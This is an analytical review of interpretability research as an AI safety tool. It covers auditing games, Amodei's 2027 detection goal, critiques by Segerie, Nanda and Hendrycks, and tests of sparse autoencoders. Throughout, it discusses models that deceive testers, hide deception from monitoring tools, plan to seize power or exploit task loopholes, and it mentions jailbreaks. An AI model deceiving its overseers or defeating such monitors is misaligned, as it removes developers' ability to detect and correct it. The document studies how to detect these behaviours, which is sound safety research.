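The 2019 auditing claim shows how to code such statements. The promised benefit is that developers would find dangerous flaws in a model before releasing it, but how reliably they would find them is harder to determine. The Clarity team wanted tools that would catch any problematic behaviour, and tested its progress with an "auditing game". One researcher would secretly alter an image network so that, for instance, it classified pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another would then try to identify the change by studying the network's internals, without looking at its errors. The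 team aimed for reliability within this game, but Olah only hoped that success would carry over to real safety problems, and the claim excluded models that deceive the tools.

Hubinger wrote that interpretability tools should be useful up to AGI, but he gave no date, and AGI could arrive at any time. The method was to reverse-engineer the network, inspecting every neuron if necessary. He presented interpretability as helpful but did not call it necessary.

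| What is promised | How reliably | By when | By what method | Called necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger on Olah, 2019: find flaws before release (hope) | Reliably in the auditing game; excludes models that deceive the tools | No date; up to AGI | Reverse engineering, neuron by neuron | No |
| Olah and colleagues, 2020: a science of features and circuits, with no stated safety benefit | Rigorous for small parts | No date | Tracing neurons and weights | Not discussed |
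| Olah to 80,000 Hours, 2021: full understanding, or failing that some warning of problems (hope) | From complete confidence down to "some probability" | No date | Circuits, then larger structures | No, one agenda among several |
| Nanda, 2022: 19 possible benefits, including detecting deception (hopes) | No figures | No date | Varies by benefit | No |
| Anthropic, 2023: find unsafe parts of models or show that they are safe (hope) | Possibly strong guarantees | No date | Reverse engineering, alongside other safety research | "Best bet" if safety is medium-hard |
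| Olah, 2023: eventually contribute to safety (hope) | No figure | No date | Solve superposition, then scale up | Not claimed |
| OpenAI, 2023: solve the core problems of controlling superintelligence (goal) | Success not guaranteed | Four years | AI safety researchers, with automated interpretability as one check | One part of the plan |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023, and *Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024: help to monitor and steer models (hope) | No figure | No date | SAEs | Not claimed |

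### Segerie's case against the promises

The most thorough criticism at the time came from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught courses for newcomers to AI safety. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Segerie went through Nanda's list almost item by item and concluded that too many talented people were working on interpretability. Of the 16 projects at the end of one training programme in June 2023, 14 were about interpretability. Segerie thought many of these people could reduce risk more by doing something else, but didn't want the research to stop.

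One premise is that people can usually get the promised benefit more easily without interpretability. Auditors were already evaluating models by talking to them, and Segerie noted that interpretability had played no part in finding "jailbreaks", the prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards. Shah partly accepted this standard in his 2023 reply. Writing in a personal capacity, he said he was keen to apply interpretability to practical tasks, partly because "the downstream task keeps you honest". Two years later, Google DeepMind's team announced its turn to pragmatic interpretability. Segerie's premise is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can compare interpretability with simpler methods on the same task, as they later did with SAEs.

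Segerie's second premise is that researchers were far from being able to detect deception. Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against a deceptive model, and Segerie judged that the field had reached the second lowest. There might also be nothing to detect, because a model that would seize power given the chance may not be planning to do so beforehand, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for finding itself in a jungle.

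Segerie preferred to monitor the reasoning that models write out, and estimated about a 60% chance that future models would have to do their dangerous planning in more or less readable text. This alternative has since become somewhat less appealing because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply by Dmitry Vaintrob, addressed more general versions of these objections, including the claim that a network could hide deception as effectively as good encryption hides a message. Vaintrob agreed that such networks are possible, but argued that training produces only certain kinds of program, and that these need not include perfectly hidden ones. This fairly answers the claim that detection is impossible, but it doesn't show that any existing tool can detect deception.

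The third premise is that nobody had described a convincing end point. Suppose researchers could list every feature in a model and found one that responds to guns. They couldn't tell from the list whether the model was dangerous or simply recognised guns. Segerie thought full reverse engineering was no more promising, since it was hard even in small models. One well-known study explained why GPT-2 small, an early language model, ranked "Mary" above "John" as the next word in a sentence, but not why those two names were the candidates.

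Vaintrob also thought a complete explanation unlikely, but suggested that safety might not require one. An engineer can tell whether a bridge will stand without studying every crystal in the steel, because small-scale details affect the bridge only through a few quantities such as strain. If networks are organised similarly, deception would be a large-scale behaviour, and a monitor might need to check only a handful of such behaviours for each word the model produces. Vaintrob called this a "plausible myth" and didn't consider it more likely than not.

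Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, was less hopeful about partial understanding. He thought mechanistic interpretability would probably have to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful. He estimated that an adequate explanation of a trillion-parameter model would fill at least 200,000 pages.

Segerie's last premise is that interpretability could do harm. It might give developers a false sense of control, make companies look more responsible than they are, or help them build more powerful models. In a reply to the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he distrusted arguments that people should avoid useful work because it might encourage others to behave badly. He also argued that making AI safe by design requires understanding what is going on inside it.

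Ngo mainly objected to demanding a detailed account of the benefits before a scientific breakthrough, since nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people knew what it was. But he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and Shah.

Ngo's argument is a good reason to fund some basic research, but it supports only what Joly calls a generic promise. If the benefits of interpretability are unforeseeable, nobody can be confident that detecting deception will be one of them, or that it will come in time. Vaintrob conceded that AGI would very likely arrive before researchers had even rough tools for tracking deception. Segerie had the stronger case on the specific promises in Nanda's list, although the replies showed that the research could be worthwhile without them.

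### What had changed by the end of 2024

The largest change concerned deception. In 2019 Hubinger set aside models that try to fool interpretability tools, but by 2023, according to Segerie, auditing for deception was the main reason people gave for doing interpretability. Claims about the importance of interpretability also became stronger. Olah had presented his agenda as one of several, and Anthropic later called it the best bet for one range of scenarios.

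Researchers also moved from inspecting the neurons of image networks by hand to training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models. In 2021 Olah described automation as a fallback that he didn't much like, partly because he wanted people to do the understanding, but in 2023 automation was central to OpenAI's plan.

The ultimate aim stayed the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review from April 2024, still defined the field by its ambition to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, and by its strong motivation to make AI safer. Auditing also remained one of the main promised benefits.

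Nearly all of the claims were still hopes without dates, so sponsors had little to hold anyone to. The exception was OpenAI's four-year goal, but it covered a much broader programme, and the team responsible for it no longer existed. In April 2025, Amodei set a prominent goal specifically for interpretability, with a deadline of 2027.

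## The goal of detecting most model problems by 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also wrote that, on the field's current trajectory, he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. He called this an "MRI for AI". No prominent earlier claim about interpretability had been so specific about both the result and the date.

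The 2027 target is a company goal, and Amodei attached no probability to it. The MRI bet is Amodei's own high-confidence forecast for April 2030 to April 2035. Missing the goal would be only modest evidence against the forecast, since a company can reasonably aim for something years before its chief executive expects it. The forecast also depends on the "current trajectory" continuing. If Anthropic moved its researchers to other work and the MRI was never built, Amodei could say that this condition had not been met.

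### What would count as success

The 2027 goal needs clearer definitions before anyone can say whether Anthropic has met it. "Problems" is very broad, since the scan that Amodei hoped for in the long run would detect a model's ordinary cognitive weaknesses as well as lying and power-seeking. "Most" requires a complete list of problems, which nobody has for any real model, and it is unclear whether a plan to seize power counts the same as a habit of flattering users. "Reliably" could mean few misses, few false alarms or both. "By 2027" strictly means before January 1, 2027, but people often use such phrases to mean by the end of the year. The goal also doesn't specify which models it covers, or whether investigators may question the model as well as use interpretability.

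A blind audit would be the most direct test. Independent testers would take 200 copies of a model, train a hidden problem into 100 of them, and ask a team to find the altered ones with interpretability tools. Anthropic had already tried a similar exercise on a small scale, much like the Clarity team's auditing game. A "red team" planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" looked for it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help an investigation, but the exercise used one flawed model and no clean ones, so it couldn't measure a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

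Suppose that in the larger audit the team flags 80 of the 100 altered models and 10 of the 100 clean ones. Its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. The team has found most of the problems, but whether its verdicts are reliable depends on how common problems are outside the test. If 50 of every 1,000 models have a serious hidden problem, the same rates give these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
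|---|---|---|---|
| Has a problem | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Has no problem | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only about 30% of the flagged models have a problem, which may be acceptable if investigators can check each alarm another way. A cleared model has about a 1.2% chance of having a problem, down from 5% before the audit. This is a real improvement, but it offers little reassurance about a model that could do catastrophic harm.

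The overall rate can also hide the failures that matter most. If 70 of 100 planted problems were loophole-seeking and 30 were attempts to deceive the developers, the team could find 80 of them by catching 68 of the loophole cases and only 12 of the deceptive ones. Testers would therefore need to set a threshold for each type of problem in advance.

Planted problems may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, so another test on real models would be worth running. Before each release, Anthropic would deposit a sealed list of the problems its interpretability team had found. A year later, outside evaluators would collect the serious problems that anyone had found by any method and count how many were on the list. Twelve out of twenty would count as "most". The test would miss problems that nobody ever finds.

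Comparing two equally skilled teams would show how much interpretability had helped. Both would audit the same 200 models for planted problems, but only one would have access to the models' internals. If the team that could only observe behaviour found 75 of the problems and the other found 80, Anthropic might claim to have met its goal, though interpretability would have added only five.

### The argument behind the target

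Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and found it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. He thought people couldn't stop AI progress but could influence the order in which things happened. He therefore argued that more effort could help interpretability mature before models became that powerful.

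Amodei also argued that interpretability was urgent. Behaviour is poor evidence about a model that may be deceiving its testers, and opacity makes it hard to settle how serious the danger is. Researchers had no solid real-world evidence of AI systems deceiving people to gain power, partly because they couldn't detect a model thinking about doing so. Some people found the theoretical arguments for this danger compelling and others found them laughable, and he sympathised with both. Interpretability might also allow developers to block all jailbreaks systematically, and lenders to use AI in mortgage decisions that the law requires them to explain. These are good reasons to want reliable interpretability, but they aren't evidence that it is achievable.

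To support the 2027 goal, Amodei relied mainly on recent progress. He wrote that researchers could now trace a model's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it, neither of which they could do a year earlier. This is the weakest step in the argument, because researchers can find more features and circuits without finding more problems. Amodei himself acknowledged "a gap from abstract theory to practical value". The blue-team exercise is the only evidence he offered that bears directly on the goal.

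The scan must also remain independent of training. Amodei compared it to a test set, the data researchers withhold during training so they can check the model fairly afterwards. He therefore advised against training directly on interpretability results, which Nanda also expected would teach a model to defeat the tools. Amodei also advised against consulting the results too often in one training run, since each use leaks a little information about the test. This advice is hard to reconcile with his picture of a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again. A company could reduce the problem by reserving some detectors for a final check, but it couldn't treat and rescan a model indefinitely.

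One of Amodei's two requests to governments was a transparency rule requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models before release. He opposed making these tests compulsory because the practice was too undeveloped for it to be clear what a law should require. The transparency rule hardly depends on his promise, since disclosure would be useful even if it showed that the tools found nothing.

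His other request, for export controls on advanced chips to China, depends more heavily on the promise. Amodei thought that well-enforced controls could give the United States a lead of one or two years, and that democracies could use part of it to get interpretability ready before they built the most powerful systems. But by his own dates, if such systems arrived at the end of 2027, the MRI would follow more than two years later if it was ready in April 2030, and more than seven years later if it took until 2035. Amodei did worry that there might not be enough time. The lead would be long enough only if powerful AI came later than his earliest dates or interpretability came sooner than his forecast, so the argument depends heavily on the 2027 goal.

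A lead gives interpretability more time only if companies slow down, and in a footnote Amodei was "quite skeptical" that they would, even within democracies. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. The argument is partly circular, because interpretability may get the time it needs only after it has succeeded. A tool much less capable than an MRI could still provide that evidence by catching one model in a dangerous plan. Amodei also thought both policies were good ideas anyway, and had long supported chip controls for other reasons, so they would still have some justification if the promise failed.

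Amodei also used the essay to recruit. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, warned competitors that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage from it, and invited neuroscientists to join the field. Van Lente describes promises gaining support in this way, and a date two years away gave people a reason to move quickly.

### Whether any method can be highly reliable

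In May 2025 Nanda, writing in a personal capacity, rejected the idea that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful AI. He said he had once believed this, and had even believed that interpretability was the only such path. He first criticized the stronger claim, then corrected his framing because Amodei had not explicitly made that claim.

Nanda agreed with critics of behavioural testing that a deceptive model could pass such tests, but thought they overlooked comparable weaknesses in interpretability. Its tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers against which to check their explanations. Models also seem to contain messy rules for many rare special cases alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the cleaner part but couldn't be sure. Above all, it is very hard to prove that something is absent,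 since even an auditor who understood 99% of a model couldn't be sure what the rest contained.

He tentatively suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that a detector catches at least 99.9% of dangerous models, testers would need to try it on roughly 3,000 of them without a miss. Those models would also have to resemble the future systems that people are worried about.

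But Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect "most" problems. A detection rate of 80% could meet that goal and still fall far short of Nanda's standard, so Anthropic could succeed even if Nanda is entirely right. Amodei also wrote that he didn't mean interpretability was the only way to reduce risk. He and Nanda differed more over the value of a clean scan. Amodei expected scans to be a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models, whereas Nanda thought interpretability might demonstrate misalignment but that finding none would reveal little. In the worked example, a clean result was informative because the testers knew the detection rate. Nanda has the better argument here because nobody would know that rate for a system much more intelligent than its examiners.

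He was less confident about the long run, because he couldn't predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. In the meantime he wanted several imperfect layers of defence. For example, probes that need little compute could run all the time and trigger more intensive checks when they detected something. A mediocre tool can be worth having if it catches some of the dangerous models that other tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an interpretability tool misses half. Only 10% get past both if their failures are unrelated, but the tool adds nothing if it fails on every model that the behavioural tests miss. Seven months later, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned to pragmatic interpretability.

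### Whether reverse engineering is the wrong approach

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) went further and recommended assuming that the programme will fail. Their essay, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, appeared in the online magazine AI Frontiers about three weeks after Amodei's. Dan Hendrycks works on representation engineering, a rival approach that studies patterns of activity across many neurons and changes them to alter a model's behaviour.

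Hendrycks and Hiscott's theoretical argument is that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. They doubted that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. If that were possible, they reasoned, the model could probably have been far smaller. A simplified explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

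This is a strong argument against ambitious interpretability, but a weaker one against Amodei's goal, since detecting problems doesn't require understanding most of a model's workings. But the point about unusual cases still applies, because a detector that works on a model's common behaviour could easily miss misbehaviour that occurs only in rare circumstances.

The essay also makes an argument from the track record, listing five methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

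- Feature visualisation, from 2015, produces images that strongly activate a neuron. Many of the images were hard to interpret, and neurons were often polysemantic.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a decision. A 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values.
- In 2021 researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The pattern vanished when they used a different dataset.
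- In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The components they identified worked less well after a slight change in the task's format.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". That is too strong, because they selected failures and left out the blue teams that had used interpretability productively a few months earlier. They also grouped together methods with quite different aims. But clear explanations have repeatedly failed when someone changed the data or the format, so a detector might also be unreliable on new models. That is a good reason to put lower odds on meeting the 2027 goal than Amodei did.

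The newsletter version of the essay reported that Google DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability as a whole, while the website version said this only of sparse autoencoders. The difference matters because a laboratory can drop one method and keep looking for a better one.

The disagreement with Amodei is also smaller than it seems. Hendrycks and Hiscott pointed out that a real MRI shows blood flow in brain regions and can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron, so they thought an "MRI for AI" might be useful if it worked from the top down. Representation engineering reads a model's internal activity, much as probes do. If it could detect most problems by 2027, Amodei could reasonably say that interpretability had met the goal, and Hendrycks could say that reverse engineering hadn't been necessary.

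These three positions roughly fit MacKenzie's certainty trough, with a confident promoter, a doubtful maker and a dismissive outsider, but two details weaken the fit. Amodei thanked Olah, who is as close to the research as anyone, for feedback on a draft, and Nanda was judging a much stricter standard than the one in Anthropic's goal.

### How Anthropic restated the goal

Amodei returned to interpretability in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, presenting it as one of four defences against AI systems acting on their own in harmful ways, alongside better training, monitoring combined with public disclosure of problems, and coordination through industry and law. He said that Anthropic had begun using interpretability to audit new models for deception and power-seeking before release. He said its special value is that people could "in principle" use it to work out what a model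 would do in a situation nobody can test, much as someone who opens a watch that is ticking normally may see that it will soon break.

The dated goal in that discussion was to train Claude so that it almost never went against the spirit of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's intended values. Amodei thought this was feasible during 2026. Interpretability would help check whether the training had worked. This was a more modest role than he had given it nine months earlier, though he remained optimistic about the defences as a whole.

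The argument for buying time changed too. In January, Amodei still favoured chip controls that would give democracies time to build AI more carefully, and considered it untenable to slow the technology substantially. By September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) was calling on developers to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention in general could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) named the ability to look inside a model as one of three things that determine whether people lose control of it, along with careful training and developers' willingness to hold a model back.

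Anthropic set a more specific goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the wording of this goal, which was set on February 19, 2026 and due on October 1. The company would assess whether Claude's behaviour was in line with its constitution, and would "aim to use interpretability" to produce "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also planned to check its methods on models that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic had high confidence in the other parts of the goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts, partly because there might not be enough time to analyse a new model before its release.

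Anthropic didn't present this as a version of the 2027 goal, but it is the nearest dated successor on the roadmap. The standard is much lower, because a team could provide meaningful signal by finding one important problem that behavioural tests had missed, even if it overlooked most of the others. But the roadmap goal also requires a contribution beyond what simpler methods provide, which Amodei's wording did not.

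Anthropic retired the goal on October 19, eighteen days after it fell due. The company reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that evidence from it appeared in all recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. But it gave no figure for how much interpretability had added to behavioural testing. On the same day it announced that it had met its separate goal of finding holes in its safeguards, citing an automated system that had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. The interpretability goal had no equivalent test, so outsiders can't tell from the update whether Anthropic achieved it.

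Anthropic (2026) says on the roadmap that it will try not to make goals less ambitious "simply because we can't execute". It said it retired this one because it wanted more time to consider which goals would be most effective for alignment. That may well be true, and most of the retired goal concerned matters other than interpretability. The company still expects to carry out systematic alignment audits by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. However, the goals it listed on October 19 include no dated target for interpretability. In December, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was now focusing more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

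## How sparse autoencoders did when tested on practical tasks

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against simpler methods more thoroughly than most other interpretability tools. They had three main hopes for SAEs, none with a deadline or numerical target. The first was a readable inventory of a model's concepts. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* examines the strongest version of this hope, that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely. The second was more robust detectors, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should depend on the concept itself and not on coincidental patterns in its training examples. The third was more precise steering, in which increasing one feature would change one thing about the model's behaviour.

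Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check an SAE against, so early work relied on substitute measures, chiefly how well an SAE reproduced the model's activity. In 2025, several groups instead compared SAEs with other methods on the same tasks.

### Reconstruction error

An SAE never reproduces a model's activity exactly. The difference, called the reconstruction error, contains whatever the SAE's features leave out. To see how much this matters, researchers run the model with the SAE's version in place of the original activity and measure how much the model's loss, or error in predicting text, increases.

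Researchers often report "loss recovered", which compares the damage from replacing a layer's activity with the SAE's version to the damage from replacing it with zeros. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the SAE's version and 12 with zeros. The SAE adds 0.2 and the zeros add 10, so the SAE has recovered 98% of the loss. But zeroing a whole layer's activity damages a model so badly that almost any reasonable substitute scores well.

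A stricter measure is how much less compute would have trained an equally bad model. Suppose that loss is proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05, so that ten times as much compute lowers it by about 11%. Raising the loss from 2.0 to 2.2 is then equivalent to training with (2.2/2.0)^(1/0.05) = 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times less compute. With these invented numbers, an SAE that recovers 98% of the loss leaves a model about as good as one trained with 15% of the original compute.

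The answer depends heavily on the assumed curve. With an exponent of −0.1, the same SAE would correspond to 39% of the compute. Bushnaq raised this problem in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. A researcher who replied agreed that it was real and easy to overlook, but said that finding the right curve for a model is usually quite hard. The researcher guessed that SAEs could be useful despite a large loss of effective compute, and preferred to judge them by practical tasks.

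A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is acceptable for some purposes. When researchers steer a model, they can change one feature and then add the error back, so the model keeps its abilities. Adding the error back doesn't help an auditor who wants a complete inventory of what the model represents, because the auditor could read every feature and still not know what the error contains.

### Detecting harmful requests

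Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether SAEs could help detect users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. They chose this task partly because they expected SAEs to have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe uses all of a model's activity at one point in the network, so it can easily learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features should be less able to learn these differences, and so should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

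The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections. The test prompts included jailbreaks that were not in the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The score was the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature couldn't separate the training examples well. A probe using about 20 features separated them well and also did well on new prompts of a familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

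Reconstruction error was part of the problem. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had discarded information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

Because the linear probe was nearly perfect, SAEs could at best have matched it on this task. The team also couldn't tell whether its SAEs had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the concept isn't a simple combination of a few features. It concluded that SAEs were unlikely to be a "magic bullet" and paused fundamental research on them, several months before it announced its wider change of direction.

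A single task might suit SAEs badly, so the broader study by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, is more informative. It used 113 yes-or-no datasets, with questions such as whether a headline had made the front page. The study simulated a practitioner who tries five standard probing methods on one set of examples, then uses the best one on fresh examples. It then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the practitioner's final results. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAE probes and reporting the one with the best test score, which will probably turn up a winner by luck.

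With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples, or made one answer much rarer than the other. The practitioner now chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but average performance still did not improve. In separate direct comparisons, SAE probes were no better than a standard linear probe when many training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test examples differed from the training examples, such as when they were in another language.

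An SAE probe is at least easier to inspect when it fails. One detector for the phrase "living room" relied on a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also on one for scientific equipment. Removing the less relevant features improved its score by 0.024. So SAE probes can also learn accidental patterns, which researchers had hoped they would avoid.

The follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the results as substantially more negative than those in an earlier post, and warns that good reconstruction may be a poor guide to success on practical tasks. In several cases where SAEs had looked promising, the researchers matched their performance by improving the simpler method. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and Google DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent. Still, their agreement across so many datasets is strong evidence against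 the hope that SAEs would make detectors sturdier, at least for the SAEs of early 2025.

### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making a model bring a given concept into its answers. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, so each one had a feature that was supposed to represent it. There were 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. An AI judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on including the concept, on following the user's instruction and on fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero, so an answer that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question gets an overall score of zero.

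The researchers also tested how well each method detected the concepts in text. These are the averages for some of the methods:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of retraining | 0.615 | Not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its published label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
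| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | Not tested | 0.914 |

The difference in means, about the simplest steering vector, is the model's average activity over texts with a concept minus its average over texts without it. It beat SAEs at both tasks, and simple steering also beat them in Anthropic's later work on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

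Much of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from bad feature labels. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which only matched the score from counting words. Choosing features this way did not improve steering. Success at detection did not guarantee success at steering, since the linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering.

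In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal. They labelled SAE features with the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They kept the features that best matched their tags and chose a steering strength for each one separately. On several of the 11 sites they used, SAE steering came close to the score that AxBench had reported for LoRA, though prompting was still better.

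This shows that AxBench understated what SAE features can do, but the comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. The LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen used new ones and kept those for which the SAE had a good feature. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. The new method also needs labelled data, whereas a major attraction of SAEs was that they could find concepts without any. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful in research than in products.

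### Random networks and a dead salmon

The hope that SAEs would provide a readable inventory of a model's features rested largely on automated scores, which measure how well an AI-written label for a feature predicts where the feature will be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) computed these scores for models that had learned little or nothing. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models. The resulting features often scored about as well as those from the original models, especially in the larger models.

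A likely reason is that text has structure before any network processes it. The word "Texas" enters a model as the same list of numbers every time, and random layers change this list without erasing the information in it. An SAE can then learn a unit that is active on "Texas", and the label will be accurate even though the network has learned nothing about states. When the researchers gave each word a new random list every time it appeared, the scores fell almost to chance.

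Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores didn't reflect. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as features for abstract concepts should, while in random models they stayed tied to one word or a few. So SAEs detect something the model learned in training, but a high average score isn't enough to establish this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this criticism to the whole field, arguing that probes, SAEs and circuit-finding methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that contain nothing to explain. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond. The scan covered so many small regions that some matched the photographs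 by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

The most direct remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If k of B copies score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if four of 100 copies do, the p-value is 5/101, or about 0.05. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the real network.

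The paper tried this on BERT, an early language model. Linear probes at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised versions. Probes on Pythia predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Much of this information was already present before the first layer, although the final layers of the trained model added to it.

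Randomised copies can't solve what the paper describes as the deeper problem, that several incompatible explanations may fit the same evidence. Suppose a network has two internal switches, A and B, which both copy the input, and the output is on if either switch is on. A researcher who disables B sees no change and concludes that A alone produces the output, while another who disables A concludes that B does. To find out that both matter, they need a different test, such as forcing A on while the input is off. The output then comes on, which the explanation that uses only B fails to predict. Real networks often have such backup routes, and the two paths from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku raise the same possibility.

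The paper therefore recommends that researchers state exactly what they are trying to explain, how badly their best explanation fits, how much it varies with the data and settings, and which alternatives they have not ruled out. These are sensible requirements for any claim about how a model works, and most are easy to meet. The comparison with random networks matters less for a practical detector. If the detector works, a company that wants to catch harmful requests can use information that a random network would also have preserved. Kantamneni and colleagues' comparisons with simpler methods are more useful to that company.

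### Finding what nobody was looking for

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from these requirements because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. SAEs have also done best in exploratory work. An SAE produces a list of features that may surprise the researcher, whereas a probe can find only what the researcher has thought to look for.

SAEs helped Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind find a flaw in their data during their own negative study. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that only the harmless prompts included questions, so a probe could have done well by detecting punctuation. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, in which the linear probe beat the SAEs. They doubted that they would have noticed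 the problem with linear probes alone, though Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts to which a linear probe responded most strongly.

An earlier example comes from InceptionV1, an image network in which researchers had found curve detectors by hand, but only for some angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs uncovered more curve detectors, which filled gaps in the set and were not apparent in any single neuron.

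Anthropic still used SAEs for exploration in 2026. When its researchers find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, they look at which features were active, and sometimes find signs of something more general, such as distress or evaluation awareness. They can then use those features as probes on other conversations. But *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) describes the process as unwieldy, because even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or particular words.

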